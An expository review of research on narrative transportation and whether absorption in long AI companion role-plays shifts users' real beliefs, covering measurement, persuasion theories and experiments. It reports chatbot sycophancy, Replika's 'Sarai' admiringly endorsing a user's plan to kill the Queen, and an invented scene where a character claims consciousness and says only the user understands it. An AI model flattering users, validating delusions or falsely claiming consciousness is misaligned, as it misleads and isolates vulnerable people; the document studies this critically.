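# Narrative transportation and belief change in long companion chats

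## What narrative transportation and companion chats are

Narrative transportation is the state of being absorbed in a story, with attention, emotion and mental imagery all centred on its events. Psychologists have studied it since the 1990s and have found that people who are more absorbed tend to hold beliefs closer to the story's. Millions of people now take part in stories they write with a chatbot. The chatbot plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character, and the story can run for months. It is much less certain that absorption affects belief in the same way in these chats, because most of the evidence comes from people who read a short text or watched a film.

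In this research, a narrative is a connected series of events. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024), a long review of the field, lists three ingredients: characters (people, or person-like things such as talking animals), events that happen over time, and cause and effect linking one event to the next. A story about a nurse who skips the vaccine, falls ill and infects her father has all three, while a leaflet listing reasons to get vaccinated has none. By the same test, an evening spent role-playing a smuggler with a chatbot as first mate is clearly a narrative, but asking the chatbot for a recipe is not.

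The term "transportation" goes back to the cognitive psychologist Richard Gerrig, who in 1993 compared the reader to a traveller who goes some distance from home, loses access to parts of the home world while away, and returns somewhat changed. Building on this comparison, Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, defined transportation as a process in which "all mental systems and capacities become focused on events occurring in the narrative". They contrasted it with elaboration, the careful weighing of a message's arguments. Someone who elaborates uses their opinions, knowledge and memories to judge the message, whereas a transported reader is temporarily distanced from those opinions, knowledge and memories.

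Later work has qualified that account. Green and Appel describe absorption as rising and falling during a story, and they report a 2023 study by Tchernev and colleagues in which people who were more transported also thought more about themselves and the real world. This matters for companion chats because the user's own life is often part of the plot.

Another gap between the original theory and chatbots is that Green and Brock limited their hypotheses to *public* narratives, a term they used in their title for stories that many people could read or watch. They left aside private storytelling, such as a role-play with a chatbot, where the only reader also writes half the story.

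A belief is what a person takes to be true, and an attitude is how favourably the person views something. A story-consistent belief is a belief about the real world that agrees with what a story states or implies. Researchers often look for one by including a context-free claim, which is a statement that would also apply outside the story. The standard example is the false claim that mental illness is contagious. Green and Brock recount that readers in a 1991 study by Gerrig and Prentice seemed to add this claim to their real-world beliefs. Some experiments also measure counterarguing (objecting to a claim, silently or aloud) or psychological closeness (how near and relevant to one's own life an event or risk feels). A few test people again weeks later to look for a sleeper effect, in which persuasion grows after the message has ended.

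### The Transportation Scale

Researchers usually measure transportation with a questionnaire that people fill in after the story. Green and Brock developed this questionnaire, the Transportation Scale, using a true story adapted from a book by Sherwin Nuland, in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl called Katie to death at a shopping mall. Readers rate 15 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). Eleven are general, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it" and "The narrative affected me emotionally". The other four are about mental images and vary with the story, for example "I had a vivid image of Katie". Three of the general items, including one about the mind wandering, are scored in reverse.

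The total therefore runs from 15 to 105. Green and Brock found scores between 31 and 99 across their first three experiments, and attributed the lack of very low scores to how gripping the text is. Many later studies instead report the average per item, on the 1 to 7 scale. Appel and colleagues published a short form in 2015. The score describes one person's experience of one story, not transportability, which is a person's lasting tendency to become absorbed in stories.

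Researchers have adapted the scale from books to film by changing "reading" to "watching", but a companion chat would need more changes. One item is "I wanted to learn how the narrative ended", and many companion chats have no ending. Another asks whether the events are relevant to the respondent's everyday life. A user who rehearses a quarrel with her real sister would score high on that item even if the chat bored her. A single rating at the end would also be a crude measure of a story that has gone on for months.

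Four neighbouring concepts overlap with transportation:

- Identification is temporarily taking on one character's perspective and goals, while transportation is absorption in the story as a whole.
- A parasocial relationship is a felt bond with a character or media figure who does not know the person, and it can last long after the absorbing story is over.
- Presence, a term from virtual-reality research, is the sense of being in a place or with someone, and it needs no plot.
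- Flow is absorption in any activity whose difficulty matches the person's skill, rock climbing included.

These concepts overlap. Busselle and Bilandzic (2008), in *Fictionality and Perceived Realism in Experiencing Stories*, treat transportation as a flow-like state in which people build a mental model of the story's setting, characters, past events and possible next events. The distinctions are even less clear in companion chats. The description "does not know the person" is an awkward fit for a chatbot that stores the user's name and history, and one session can easily produce absorption, identification and attachment together. A study that measures only one of them may attribute to it an effect that another caused.

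### How a role-play session works

A companion chat is an ongoing conversation with a chatbot that plays a friend, partner or fictional character. A role-play session is a part of that chat in which the user and the chatbot act out a story together.

The character's lines come from a language model, a program that continues a text piece by piece. In the usual set-up, the model retains nothing of the story between turns, so each time the user sends a message, the app puts together one long text and feeds it to the model. The text starts with the persona prompt, which describes the character's name, history, manner of speaking and perhaps the opening scene. Any saved notes about the user come next, followed by the conversation so far and the new message. The model then generates the character's next lines, and the app adds them to the conversation.

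The context window is the maximum length of text the model can process at once. When a long role-play outgrows it, the app has to cut or summarise the oldest part, and a promise from the first week may drop out of the story. Stored memory partly solves this problem because the app saves selected facts separately and inserts them in later turns. On Character.AI, one of the best-known companion apps, users can create their own characters and pin memories, according to a software directory's entry, *Character.AI Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*.

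Many apps also let the user reject a reply and generate another, or rewrite the reply by hand. The model then continues from whichever version the user kept. Readers of a novel can't change the text this way. Over a few hundred turns, the user can steer the story towards things she already thinks. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, also moves the story towards her views. This makes belief change harder to study, because if the story matches her beliefs at the end, she may have shaped the story rather than been persuaded by it.

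Unless the designers add labels, the text also doesn't mark which parts are fiction and which are claims about the real world. A healer character's statement that a herb cures migraine appears in the same transcript as the dragon's arrival.

### How many people use companion chatbots

Estimates of how many young people use AI companions depend heavily on what counts as companion use. The largest recent survey of young people is a Gallup study of roughly 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which Gault described in November in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). A third (33%) had used AI as a companion, while 68% had asked it for advice and 82% had used it to look up information. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers could not tell whether loneliness led to the AI use, followed from it, or shared another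 cause with it. In an 11-country survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, more than a third of adolescents and young adults had an AI companion, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026).

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports that 27% of American adult internet users are "AI companion users", based on an online sample of 4,031 in May 2026. This broad category includes anyone who had used a chatbot for entertainment or personal advice in the past six months. Within that group, 17% had role-played "scenarios" they might face, which could mean practising for a job interview, and 9% had used a chatbot for romantic chat. That works out to between 4% and 5% of adult internet users for role-play of any kind, and about 2% for romance. These smaller figures are more useful than the 27% for a question about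 stories.

Some of these users do shape the character they talk to. The summary report on the same survey, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), found that 28% had instructed their chatbot on how to treat them and 16% had customised its personality. In the Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates*, which covers young adults who were dating, engaged or married, 13% said they often role-played romantically or sexually with an AI companion.

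Most of this happens on general-purpose chatbots. In Rainie and Husser's sample 83% of companion users had used ChatGPT and only 8% Character.AI. But the dedicated apps seem to hold people for a very long time. Character.AI has about 12 million monthly users who spend on average about 120 minutes a day on it, according to a sworn court declaration that Rijo reported in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026). That is a feature film every day. The figure deserves some caution: the company filed it in bankruptcy proceedings while looking for a buyer, and the declaration leaves open whether the average dates from before or after the company ended open-ended chat for under-18s. (A buyer has since won the auction and the platform is to keep running, according to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*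 (2026).)

ChatGPT's app passed one billion monthly users in June, according to an estimate in TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). If just over 1% of those users role-play, ChatGPT has as many role-players as Character.AI has monthly users.

### Reading the numbers

Three kinds of statistic carry most of the evidence on stories and belief.

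**A difference in standard deviations** is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. For example, if people who read a story average 4.5 on a seven-point belief question, people who read something else average 4.2, and the standard deviation is 1.5, the difference is 0.3 points, or 0.2 standard deviations. This makes studies with different questionnaires comparable. An effect of 0.2 is small. If one person is picked at random from each group, the story reader has the higher score about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. At 0.5, it is about 64%.

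**A correlation** measures how closely two things go together across people, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Green and Appel report correlations of .73 to .86 between the Transportation Scale and a rival questionnaire on narrative engagement, which suggests that the two measure nearly the same thing. If transportation and story-consistent belief had a correlation of .3, a straight-line prediction would put a person one standard deviation above average in transportation 0.3 standard deviations above average in belief. That correlation would not show which one influences the other, since people who agreed with the story from the start may have found it easier to become absorbed in it.

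**A mediation estimate** is an attempt to split an effect into the part that runs through an intermediate step and the rest. Suppose a story raises transportation by 0.5 standard deviations compared with a dull text, and within each group, each extra standard deviation of transportation goes with 0.3 more belief. The indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If the story's total effect on belief is 0.2, the remaining 0.05 is attributed to everything else.

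Busselle and Bilandzic write that engagement "mediates" the relation between exposure to stories and acceptance of the beliefs in them. Claims like this usually don't demonstrate a mechanism. Experimenters assign the story at random, but not how transported each reader is, so the link between transportation and belief is still a correlation. Liking the main character, for example, could raise both transportation and agreement and produce the same statistical result. A better test is to keep the story fixed, change transportation directly, and see whether belief changes too.

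### The question in testable form

Does absorption in the role-play, apart from argument, flattery or attachment, move what users believe outside it?

A fair test would start with people who have no firm view on some context-free claim, such as that a certain herb prevents colds. They would be randomly assigned to three groups. The first would play through a story in which a character relies on the herb. The second would spend the same amount of time with the same character, just as warm and flattering, but hear the same reasons for the claim in plain conversation. The third would play the story with regular interruptions that break their absorption but don't change the plot or the character. Some weeks later, everyone would answer a health questionnaire with no apparent link to the chat. If the uninterrupted players believed the claim more than both other groups did, but felt no closer to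 the character, absorption would be the most likely explanation.

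## How absorption in a story could change a belief

In *The Kidnapping*, a short story about a student's staged kidnapping, the characters discuss real-world topics, and half of what they tell each other is false, for instance that brushing your teeth is bad for your gums. Gerrig and Prentice (1991), in *The Representation of Fictional Information*, had people read short stories containing made-up facts and then judge real-world statements. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, report that readers of *The Kidnapping* took longer to judge a statement when the story had given the false version.

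A delay of this kind is weaker evidence of belief change than it may sound. Someone who hesitates before agreeing that toothbrushing is healthy has not come to think it harmful; the story's claim has only made her slower to use what she already knew. In later experiments, though, researchers asked people how much they agreed with such statements, and stories shifted those answers too.

Gerrig and Prentice also found that readers took up context-free claims more than facts that hold only in the story's time and place. A second experiment showed that readers still kept the fictional information partly separate from their knowledge of the world. A theory therefore has to explain both why a false remark in fiction affects real beliefs and why some remarks do so more than others.

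### From attention to belief

Green and Brock's explanation starts with attention. A reader who is trying to work out how Brad will escape has little attention left for anything else. She may not notice someone coming into the room. More importantly for belief, facts that contradict the story come to mind less readily. Gerrig found something similar in 1989 using well-known history. People who read a passage that cast doubt on whether George Washington would agree to become president took longer to confirm that he had been the first president than people who read a passage without the suspense. Telling readers the real outcome beforehand did not remove the effect.

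The next step comes from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who argued that people cannot understand a statement without accepting it, at least for a moment. Rejecting it is a separate act that comes afterwards and takes effort. Green and Brock add that an absorbed reader is unlikely to make that effort. She would have to stop, step out of the story and examine a passing remark, and she would rather find out what happens to Brad. A story also gives her few prompts to do so, because it often implies its claims without stating them and comes to her as entertainment. (Researchers have since tested directly whether absorbed readers object less.)

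Gilbert's step is probably the weakest in the chain. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann (2009) point out that most of the evidence for it comes from experiments with made-up facts, such as facts about an imaginary animal called a "glark", which nobody knows enough to reject. When they used statements that people could check against their own knowledge, true and false ones had different effects on an unrelated task, which suggests that readers check plausibility automatically. Readers may therefore accept what they understand mainly when they know too little to object. If so, a story should have more trouble changing beliefs about toothbrushing than beliefs about the side effects of a drug the reader has never taken.

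Mental images matter because they make reading more like living through the events. People form strong attitudes from direct experience, and Green and Brock suggest that a vivid story can imitate it. Appel and Richter describe the same idea in terms of memory, saying that a transported reader forms memories full of sights, places and feelings, much like memories of things she has actually seen. In role-play the resemblance could be closer, since the user acts as well as imagines. Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023), in *Memory of Fictional Information*, argue that people who take part in live role-playing form memories that involve themselves, which brings the real self closer to the one in the story. Their examples are mostly physical, however, such as throwing a real stone that also counts as a stone in the story, whereas a chat user only types what her character does.

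A character's claims carry more authority when the reader is attached to the character. People listening to a political speech can ask who is speaking and what they want, but claims in a story often come from a character the reader has grown to like, and few readers question that character's expertise. *Investigating conspiracy theories in the light of narrative persuasion* (Adornetti, 2023) describes a related model by Slater and Rouner in which identification is central, because readers who identify with a character also embrace the character's beliefs. In a companion chat, the character may have asked about the user's day for a year, which could strengthen the user's attachment.

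The last step is forgetting where the claim came from. Appel and Richter cite a 2003 study by Marsh, Meade and Roediger in which readers could usually trace information to the story shortly after reading it, but were less accurate after a delay, such as a week. Absorbed readers may be especially likely to forget the source and remember only that they heard the claim somewhere, because they do little of the reflecting that would tie a claim to its source.

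### Where the standard theory of persuasion disagrees

When Green and Brock proposed their theory, research on persuasion was dominated by dual-process models, which distinguish persuasion through careful thought from persuasion through shortcuts. In the elaboration likelihood model, developed by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, people elaborate on a message, or think it through, only if they are willing and able to. Otherwise they rely on superficial cues, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert.

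Suppose a detective in a novel mentions that left-handed people die younger. Under the elaboration likelihood model, a reader might think about this claim, notice that the detective has given no evidence, and dismiss it. Or she might accept it without thinking because the detective seems clever. An absorbed reader, as Green and Brock picture her, fits neither description because she is concentrating hard, but on the plot rather than the claim.

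The two theories make different predictions about who will change their mind. If weighing arguments protects people, those who habitually think things through should resist the detective's remark better than others. Appel and Richter cite earlier experiments in which stories influenced both groups. The elaboration likelihood model also predicts that labeling a story "fiction" will weaken its influence, because the label gives readers an easy reason to discount its claims. Transportation theory predicts that the label will make little difference, because an absorbed reader isn't thinking about it.

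The sharpest disagreement is over how long the change lasts. In the elaboration likelihood model, people who think about a message form further beliefs that later support the new one. Agreement without much thought fades because it lacks this support. Readers seldom analyse the passing remarks in a story, so any effect on their beliefs should shrink within days or weeks.

Transportation theory, as Appel and Richter interpret it, predicts that the effect will last and may even grow. Someone who has just finished the novel knows that the remark about left-handed people came from a made-up detective, and gives it little weight. A month later she remembers the remark but not the detective, so she no longer has that reason to discount it and believes it more than she did at first. This is called the sleeper effect. It requires that readers forget the source fairly quickly, or stop connecting it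 with the claim, but still remember the claim. Appel and Richter tested the prediction by questioning some readers immediately and others two weeks later.

If absorbed readers accept a story's claims without objection, they have no initial doubts that could wear off and produce a sleeper effect. The two ideas are compatible only if readers discount the claims after the story, when they are no longer absorbed and a researcher gives them a questionnaire. A sleeper effect would also be poor evidence for absorption, because any message can produce one if people distrust the source and then forget it, even an advertising leaflet. Growth in the belief change over time would count against the idea that stories work only through shallow cues, but it would not show that absorption was responsible.

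Companion chats complicate the prediction further because the user sees the same name and picture every evening, whereas a reader may never open the detective novel again. The user is unlikely to forget who told her something, but she may well forget whether it came up in the story or in conversation about her real life. Gander and colleagues make the general point that a single source can carry both fact and fiction, so remembering the source does not settle which one a claim was. If the character who guards a magic archive also helped with a tax form, remembering that the character said something does little to warn the user that it may be fiction.

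### Three claims in one scene

Suppose a user plays an exiled mapmaker and the chatbot plays Maren, who keeps an archive in the kingdom of Orrowmere. They have been continuing the story most evenings since spring. One night the model generates this:

> Maren counts nine white cubes into your palm. "Salt is the only coin in Orrowmere," she says. "Pay the ferryman before he asks, and don't turn your back on him. His brother sold him to the mines, and people who have been betrayed always end up betraying someone else." She keeps hold of your hand. "The others type at me and see a program. I am conscious, and you're the only one who has ever understood that."

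The user probably won't apply the claim about salt outside Orrowmere. She has to accept it to follow the scene, and if she is deeply absorbed she may remember it for years. But it concerns a place that doesn't exist, and she can tell that from the content alone, just as people know unicorns are fictional without recalling where they heard of them. This is the kind of setting detail that Gerrig and Prentice's readers took up less. She might come away thinking that real societies have paid in salt, but that is a different claim, which the scene only hints at.

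Transportation theory makes its clearest prediction about the betrayal claim. The claim is about people in general, not Orrowmere, and the user reads it while thinking about the ferry. The ferryman also gives her an example she can picture. Few people have a settled view on the matter, so she has little knowledge with which to reject the claim. The theory predicts that she will shift slightly towards believing it, and more so the more absorbed she was. It also predicts that the shift will still be there a month later, when a friend mentions that her new boyfriend's last partner cheated on him. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that the shift will fade unless the user stopped to think about the remark. If she did, she may have noticed that one example is weak evidence for a general claim.

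The claim about consciousness is harder to classify as fiction or fact, because the speaker and listener each exist both inside and outside the story. "I" could mean Maren, who is a person in Orrowmere and therefore conscious there, or the program that generated the sentence. "You" could mean the mapmaker or the woman on her sofa. The claim is as harmless as the one about salt if it is fiction, but if it is a statement about the world, it describes the program she is using. Maren's words mention typing, which makes the second reading hard to avoid. Deciding that the scene is fiction does not help the user, who still has to decide whether this claim is part of the fiction.

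Gander and colleagues use an example from live role-playing to show how people normally separate fictional events from real ones. A player who remembers a game knows that the assassination of the king was fictional and that she really did hide in a forest. The same sorting doesn't work for a chatbot user. She really did read the words the chatbot addressed to her, but remembering the evening more carefully won't settle whether anything conscious was behind them.

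Several steps of the mechanism would push her towards belief. Facts about how language models work may be far from her mind at that moment, and many users know few such facts. She is fond of Maren, and a speaker seems well placed to know whether she herself is conscious. The forgetting step has no obvious role, because the claim is about its own source and she can hardly remember the claim but forget where it came from.

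The predictions about persistence no longer distinguish the theories either. The claim is highly personal for this user, and she will probably lie awake thinking about it. According to the elaboration likelihood model, that much thought can make a belief last, so both theories could explain it if she still believed the claim a month later.

The second half of Maren's sentence, that only the user understands, can also make a sceptical sister's doubts look like confirmation, because she becomes one of the people who don't understand. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), an analysis of dialogues with chatbots, calls this general pattern "affirmative narration". In such dialogues the chatbot comes across as an intelligent and reliable character, and familiar story templates both affirm the user and isolate them from other people. The person who alone sees the truth is a very old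 template, and a flattering one. Flattery can work even on a user who finds Orrowmere rather dull.

### Chatbots as make-believe

Several philosophers have argued that people who talk to a chatbot as if it were a person are usually pretending rather than deluded. The idea draws on Kendall Walton's 1990 theory of fiction, in which novels and films work much as toys do in children's games. If children use a cup as a stethoscope, anyone who joins the game has to treat it as one. Walton calls the cup a prop. Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* is also a prop, because anyone who reads it has to imagine that Prince Myshkin has epilepsy.

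*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) applies this to companion chats. The prop is the text the model generates. Unlike Dostoevsky's text, it changes in response to what the user writes, so both the user's messages and the model's replies determine the story's facts. One of the paper's examples is Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo. She chose his personality, and the model's replies later added that he had two other lovers, building on a fantasy she had described. "I don't actually believe he's real," Ayrin said, but she added that his effects on her life were real.

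Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, extend the pretence to what users imagine the chatbot is doing between conversations. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, applies it to individual sentences. On this view, a chatbot's output is literally meaningless because nobody means anything by it, but it has a meaning within the pretence.

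Make-believe doesn't require transportation. It means following the rules of a game, whereas transportation is how absorbed someone is in the game. A bored child can still play doctor, and a user can keep up her side of a conversation with Leo while watching television.

But make-believe without transportation doesn't explain why anyone would leave the game with a new belief either. Its main attraction is that it explains how people can have real feelings without false beliefs. Ayrin, for example, can be jealous of Leo's other lovers without thinking they exist.

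Voinea and colleagues suggest two possible ways a story could change a belief. The first is transportation, which they mention in passing. They say fiction can "transport" people and lower their defences, making them more open to its perspective. The second is what they call "leaky" fiction. A novel has chapter headings and a last page, but a companion app looks like the messaging app the user has for her real friends, stores what she told it last week and can comment on her actual life. These features could blur the boundary between fiction and reality even for someone who is barely paying attention. Her belief would then change because she was confused about what kind of thing she was reading, whether or not she was absorbed in it.

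Mallory's account also allows for an even more ordinary route, which is trust. People do learn facts about the world from chatbots, and Mallory explains this as "quasi-testimony", comparable to what scientists learn from their instruments. If the user asks Maren, in character, how much water to drink in a heatwave, the user may act on the answer because chatbots have been right about such things before. This trust would work just as well in a plain question-and-answer session.

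The make-believe view is also hard to apply to the claim about consciousness. The user pays for her groceries with a card, so we can easily tell that she only pretends that salt is money. Whether she is only pretending that Maren is conscious is much harder to tell, since she would write the same affectionate messages either way. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025), a critique in *Philosophical Psychology*, argues that comparing chatbots with interactive fiction gives some insight but does not resolve the worries about dependency and delusion.

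### Osler on hallucinating with a chatbot

The philosopher Lucy Osler's *Hallucinating with AI* (2025; final version in *Philosophy & Technology*, 2026) starts from the user's thinking instead of the story. People usually say that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it produces a falsehood. Osler argues that people can also hallucinate *with* a chatbot, when a false belief develops across the conversation and belongs to neither the person nor the chatbot alone. She uses the word loosely and says readers who dislike it can think of "distributed delusions" instead.

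The argument rests on distributed cognition, the view that thinking can extend across a person and the things they use. Its standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything down in a notebook and consults it when he needs to know something. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that the notebook is part of Otto's memory. Osler treats this as a matter of degree: a tool is more fully part of someone's thinking the more they trust it, the easier it is to reach, and the more it is tailored to them.

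Osler then gives Otto a chatbot in place of the notebook. When he asks for his favourite places in New York, it gives some right answers but also lists the "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which doesn't exist. If the chatbot also shows him a generated picture of himself there, he may come to remember visiting it. On Osler's account, the error is in Otto's remembering, because the chatbot is part of how he remembers.

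Osler is more interested in cases where the false idea comes from the user. Her main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had spent weeks discussing the plan with "Sarai", his girlfriend on the companion app Replika. He told it he was a Sith assassin, a figure from *Star Wars*, and it replied admiringly. Psychiatric assessment later found that he was psychotic. Osler argues that Sarai worked both as a notebook for the plan and as something like another person who agreed with it.

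That second role matters because people rely on each other to check what is real. Osler describes hearing a ringing noise and asking her partner whether he hears it too, in case it is her tinnitus. A chatbot's agreement can feel like this kind of check, but the model has only the user's account. Osler gives the example of asking Claude how to recover a fortune that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault, and getting advice on Swiss law and lawyers. For this to happen, the user only has to experience the chatbot as a person, not think that it is one.

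Osler's argument does not need transportation. Otto's question about museums is hardly absorbing, and his case depends on how much he relies on the chatbot. In Chail's case, Osler adds repeated agreement from something that felt like company. Chail's chats also had a hero, a lover and a mission, so he may well have been absorbed in them. But he already held the central belief when the chats began, and he was ill, so his case cannot show whether the story added anything to the effect of the agreement. Osler herself calls it speculative that Sarai's replies helped turn his delusion into action.

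Her account and transportation theory would make different predictions about two users of the Orrowmere story. One has relied on Maren for a year, for recipes and advice as well as adventures, and now finds the story a bit tedious. The other met Maren an hour ago and has no particular reason to trust her, but is deeply absorbed in the ferry crossing. If reliance and agreement change beliefs, the remark about betrayal should affect the long-standing user more, but if absorption changes them, it should affect the newcomer more.

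## Experiments on belief change after reading or watching a story

Short stories and films are useful for studying absorption on its own, because a reader has no year-long relationship with a short story and the text can't agree with or flatter her. In most experiments, researchers give people a story to read or watch, then ask what they believe about the world and how absorbed they were. Far fewer experiments try to change how absorbed people become.

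### A murder at the mall

Green and Brock gave 97 undergraduates Nuland's true story of Katie's murder. Nuland wrote it to explain how the body dies, so it contains no argument about crime or psychiatry. Green and Brock therefore asked about beliefs that a reader might draw from the events: how often someone is stabbed to death in the United States or at a mall in Ohio, whether psychiatric patients who live in an institution should be free to go out unsupervised, whether good people often suffer, and whether crime pays. They then compared the more transported half of the readers with the less transported half. They repeated the comparison with 274 students in their third experiment.

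The table shows the differences between the two halves in standard deviations, calculated from the averages that Green and Brock report. A positive number means that the more transported half held beliefs more consistent with the story.

| Belief | Experiment 1 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal stabbings are common | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Psychiatric patients need restrictions | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| The world is unjust | 0.23 | 0.29 |
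| Crime doesn't pay | 0.10 | 0.36 |

Most of these differences are small. The largest, 0.43, equals about one step on one of two eight-point questions. The pattern also changed between experiments. The difference for "crime doesn't pay" was almost zero in the first and the largest in the third. Some of this variation is probably noise, since answers to the two questions in the just-world measure were barely correlated. But when Green and Brock combined these results with those of their smaller second experiment, all four differences were statistically significant.

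People who already thought malls were dangerous might have found the story more gripping. Green and Brock checked this with another 50 students, whose beliefs they had recorded five to nine weeks before the reading. Earlier beliefs did not predict transportation, and the more transported students changed their minds more about psychiatric patients and about justice. However, a moderate correlation between earlier beliefs and transportation could easily go unnoticed in a group of 50. Green and Appel describe a 2010 study by McFerran and colleagues in which prior beliefs did matter. People who believed in their own good luck were more transported into an advertisement about a lottery win, at least when nothing distracted them.

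### Reading for difficult words

For their fourth experiment, Green and Brock switched to an adventure story called "Two Were Left". A boy and his dog are adrift on an iceberg with no food. The boy makes a knife from a splint on his leg and thinks about killing the dog, but can't do it. The dog is starving too but doesn't attack him. A passing pilot then sees the sun glinting on the knife, which the boy has thrown away.

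Seventy-nine students read the story normally. Another 87 had to look for words and sentences in it that would be too hard for a fourth-grade reader, about nine years old. A control group of 135 read an unrelated story or no story. (Green and Brock report 258 participants, but the groups they analysed add up to 301.) Everyone rated statements about loyalty and friendship, such as "A person should lay down their life for their best friend".

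| Group | Transportation (15 to 105) | Story-consistent belief (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal reading | 63.81 | 4.86 |
| Looking for hard words | 58.97 | 4.65 |
| Control group | not applicable | 4.50 |

Looking for hard words lowered transportation by about 0.4 standard deviations and story-consistent belief by about 0.3. On belief, people who read normally scored 0.36 points above the control group and those who looked for hard words scored 0.15 above it, so the task removed more than half of the story's effect. Prior beliefs are an unlikely explanation for the difference because Green and Brock assigned the tasks at random. Of their four experiments, only this one gives real support to the idea that absorption changes beliefs.

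The task probably did more than reduce absorption. The word-hunters remembered slightly less of the story, getting an average of 0.51 out of five recall questions wrong, compared with 0.11 for normal readers. When Green and Brock adjusted for this, the difference in belief was no longer statistically significant (p = .10), though it remained significant when they instead judged comprehension from the thoughts readers had written down. The word-hunters also liked the boy and the dog less, which may well have made them agree less that loyalty to the dog matters.

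Another limitation is that most of the statements are about values or about how people and dogs generally behave. A reader can't look up the answer to a question such as whether she should die for her best friend. A shift in such opinions is weak evidence about whether a story can make someone believe a factual claim, such as that a herb prevents colds.

### Raising transportation is harder than lowering it

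In their third experiment, Green and Brock also tried to make people more absorbed by telling half the readers to immerse themselves in the murder story as an actor would. The instructions ended, "You are now Joan Mason!" Joan is Katie's older sister (men read about a brother, John). These readers reported trying harder to become the character than readers who had only been told to pay attention, averaging about 47 versus 33 on a scale from 0 to 60, but their transportation scores were no higher.

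Perhaps the story was so gripping that it left little room for improvement. But later work has found the same pattern. Green and Appel reviewed studies that gave people special reading instructions or a second task, and concluded that these can reduce transportation but have not raised it above its normal level.

Using distraction to reduce absorption is a serious weakness in these experiments, because a distracted reader also understands less, enjoys the story less and forms a weaker attachment to the characters. If her beliefs then shift less, any of these effects could be the reason. Raising absorption without changing anything else would be a much better test, but few experiments do this, so most of the evidence still consists of correlations between how absorbed people say they were and what they believe.

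Several later experiments, all described by Green and Appel, solve part of the problem. In one of them, Hamby and colleagues (2017) showed people a string of numbers at the bottom of the screen and asked them to count how often one number appeared. Some counted while they read the story, and others started only after they had finished it. Counting lowered transportation only when people did it while reading. Because both groups had to do the tedious task, tedium is less likely to explain the difference between them. The experiment doesn't show whether the people who counted while reading also understood less.

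Favourable reviews can increase transportation. In experiments by Tiede and Appel (2020) and others, people who first saw a favourable review became more absorbed than people who saw a bad review or none before the same text. In studies by Tal-Or, watching with an enthusiastic viewer who secretly worked for the experimenter had a similar effect. However, praise for a story could also make people trust what it says, whether or not it absorbs them.

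A 2013 study by Johnson, Cushman and colleagues comes closest to the missing experiment. They gave some readers practice in imagining sights, sounds, smells and touch. These readers were more transported than people told to read for leisure, and they behaved more helpfully afterwards. So researchers can raise absorption and see a change in behavior. But helpfulness is not a belief about the world, and it doesn't show which of the story's claims a reader accepted.

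### What the pooled results measure

Meta-analyses combine the results of many studies, and the ones in this field are easy to misread because they compare different things. The best known, by van Laer and colleagues (2014), covers 76 articles. According to Green and Appel, it confirms that more transported people show more story-consistent feelings, beliefs, attitudes and behaviour. This finding is about as well established as any in the field, but it is a correlation, like the comparison between more and less absorbed readers of Katie's story. Pooling many such results doesn't show that transportation causes these responses.

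In a later meta-analysis (2019), van Laer, Feiereisen and Visconti found that the effect was stronger when ordinary users rather than professionals had made the story, and when people took it in alone. Companion chats fit both descriptions, but the comparison is loose because the audience in such studies normally receives a story someone else wrote.

Braddock and Dillard (2016) tested whether stories change people at all. They found that receiving a story correlated with agreeing with it at .17 for beliefs, .19 for attitudes, .17 for intentions (what people plan to do) and .23 for behaviour. A correlation of .17 is equivalent to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. The higher figure for behaviour is based on only five studies, so it is poor evidence that stories change what people do more than what they think.

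These numbers do not show that a story works better than a leaflet. Oschatz and Marker (2020) point out in *Long-term Persuasion Effects of Narrative Communication* that Braddock and Dillard included studies that compared a story with no message, with an unrelated message, or with the same people's answers before the story. Someone who reads nothing about vaccines has no reason to change her mind about them, so almost any competent message should do better than no message.

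When researchers compare stories with other messages on the same topic, the advantage of stories shrinks or depends on the outcome. Green and Appel cite a 2015 meta-analysis by Zebregs and colleagues in which statistical evidence influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories had more influence on intentions. They also describe a review of vaccination messages in which stories did better than statistics about half the time, usually by a very small amount. Oschatz and Marker examined effects after a delay and found a lasting advantage for stories on every outcome except beliefs.

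| Comparison | Beliefs | Attitudes | Intentions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braddock and Dillard: story against no message, an unrelated message or earlier answers | r = .17 | r = .19 | r = .17 | r = .23 |
| Zebregs and colleagues: story against statistics | statistics stronger | statistics stronger | story stronger | not compared |
| Oschatz and Marker: story against non-narrative message, after a delay | no significant advantage | story stronger | story stronger | story stronger |

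Of the outcomes measured, beliefs therefore show the least advantage for stories over plain messages, which is the comparison that matters most for companion chats. A user who doesn't hear about a herb in a role-play session may well hear about it in plain conversation with the same chatbot. If the plain version is as convincing, the story has no additional effect on what the user believes.

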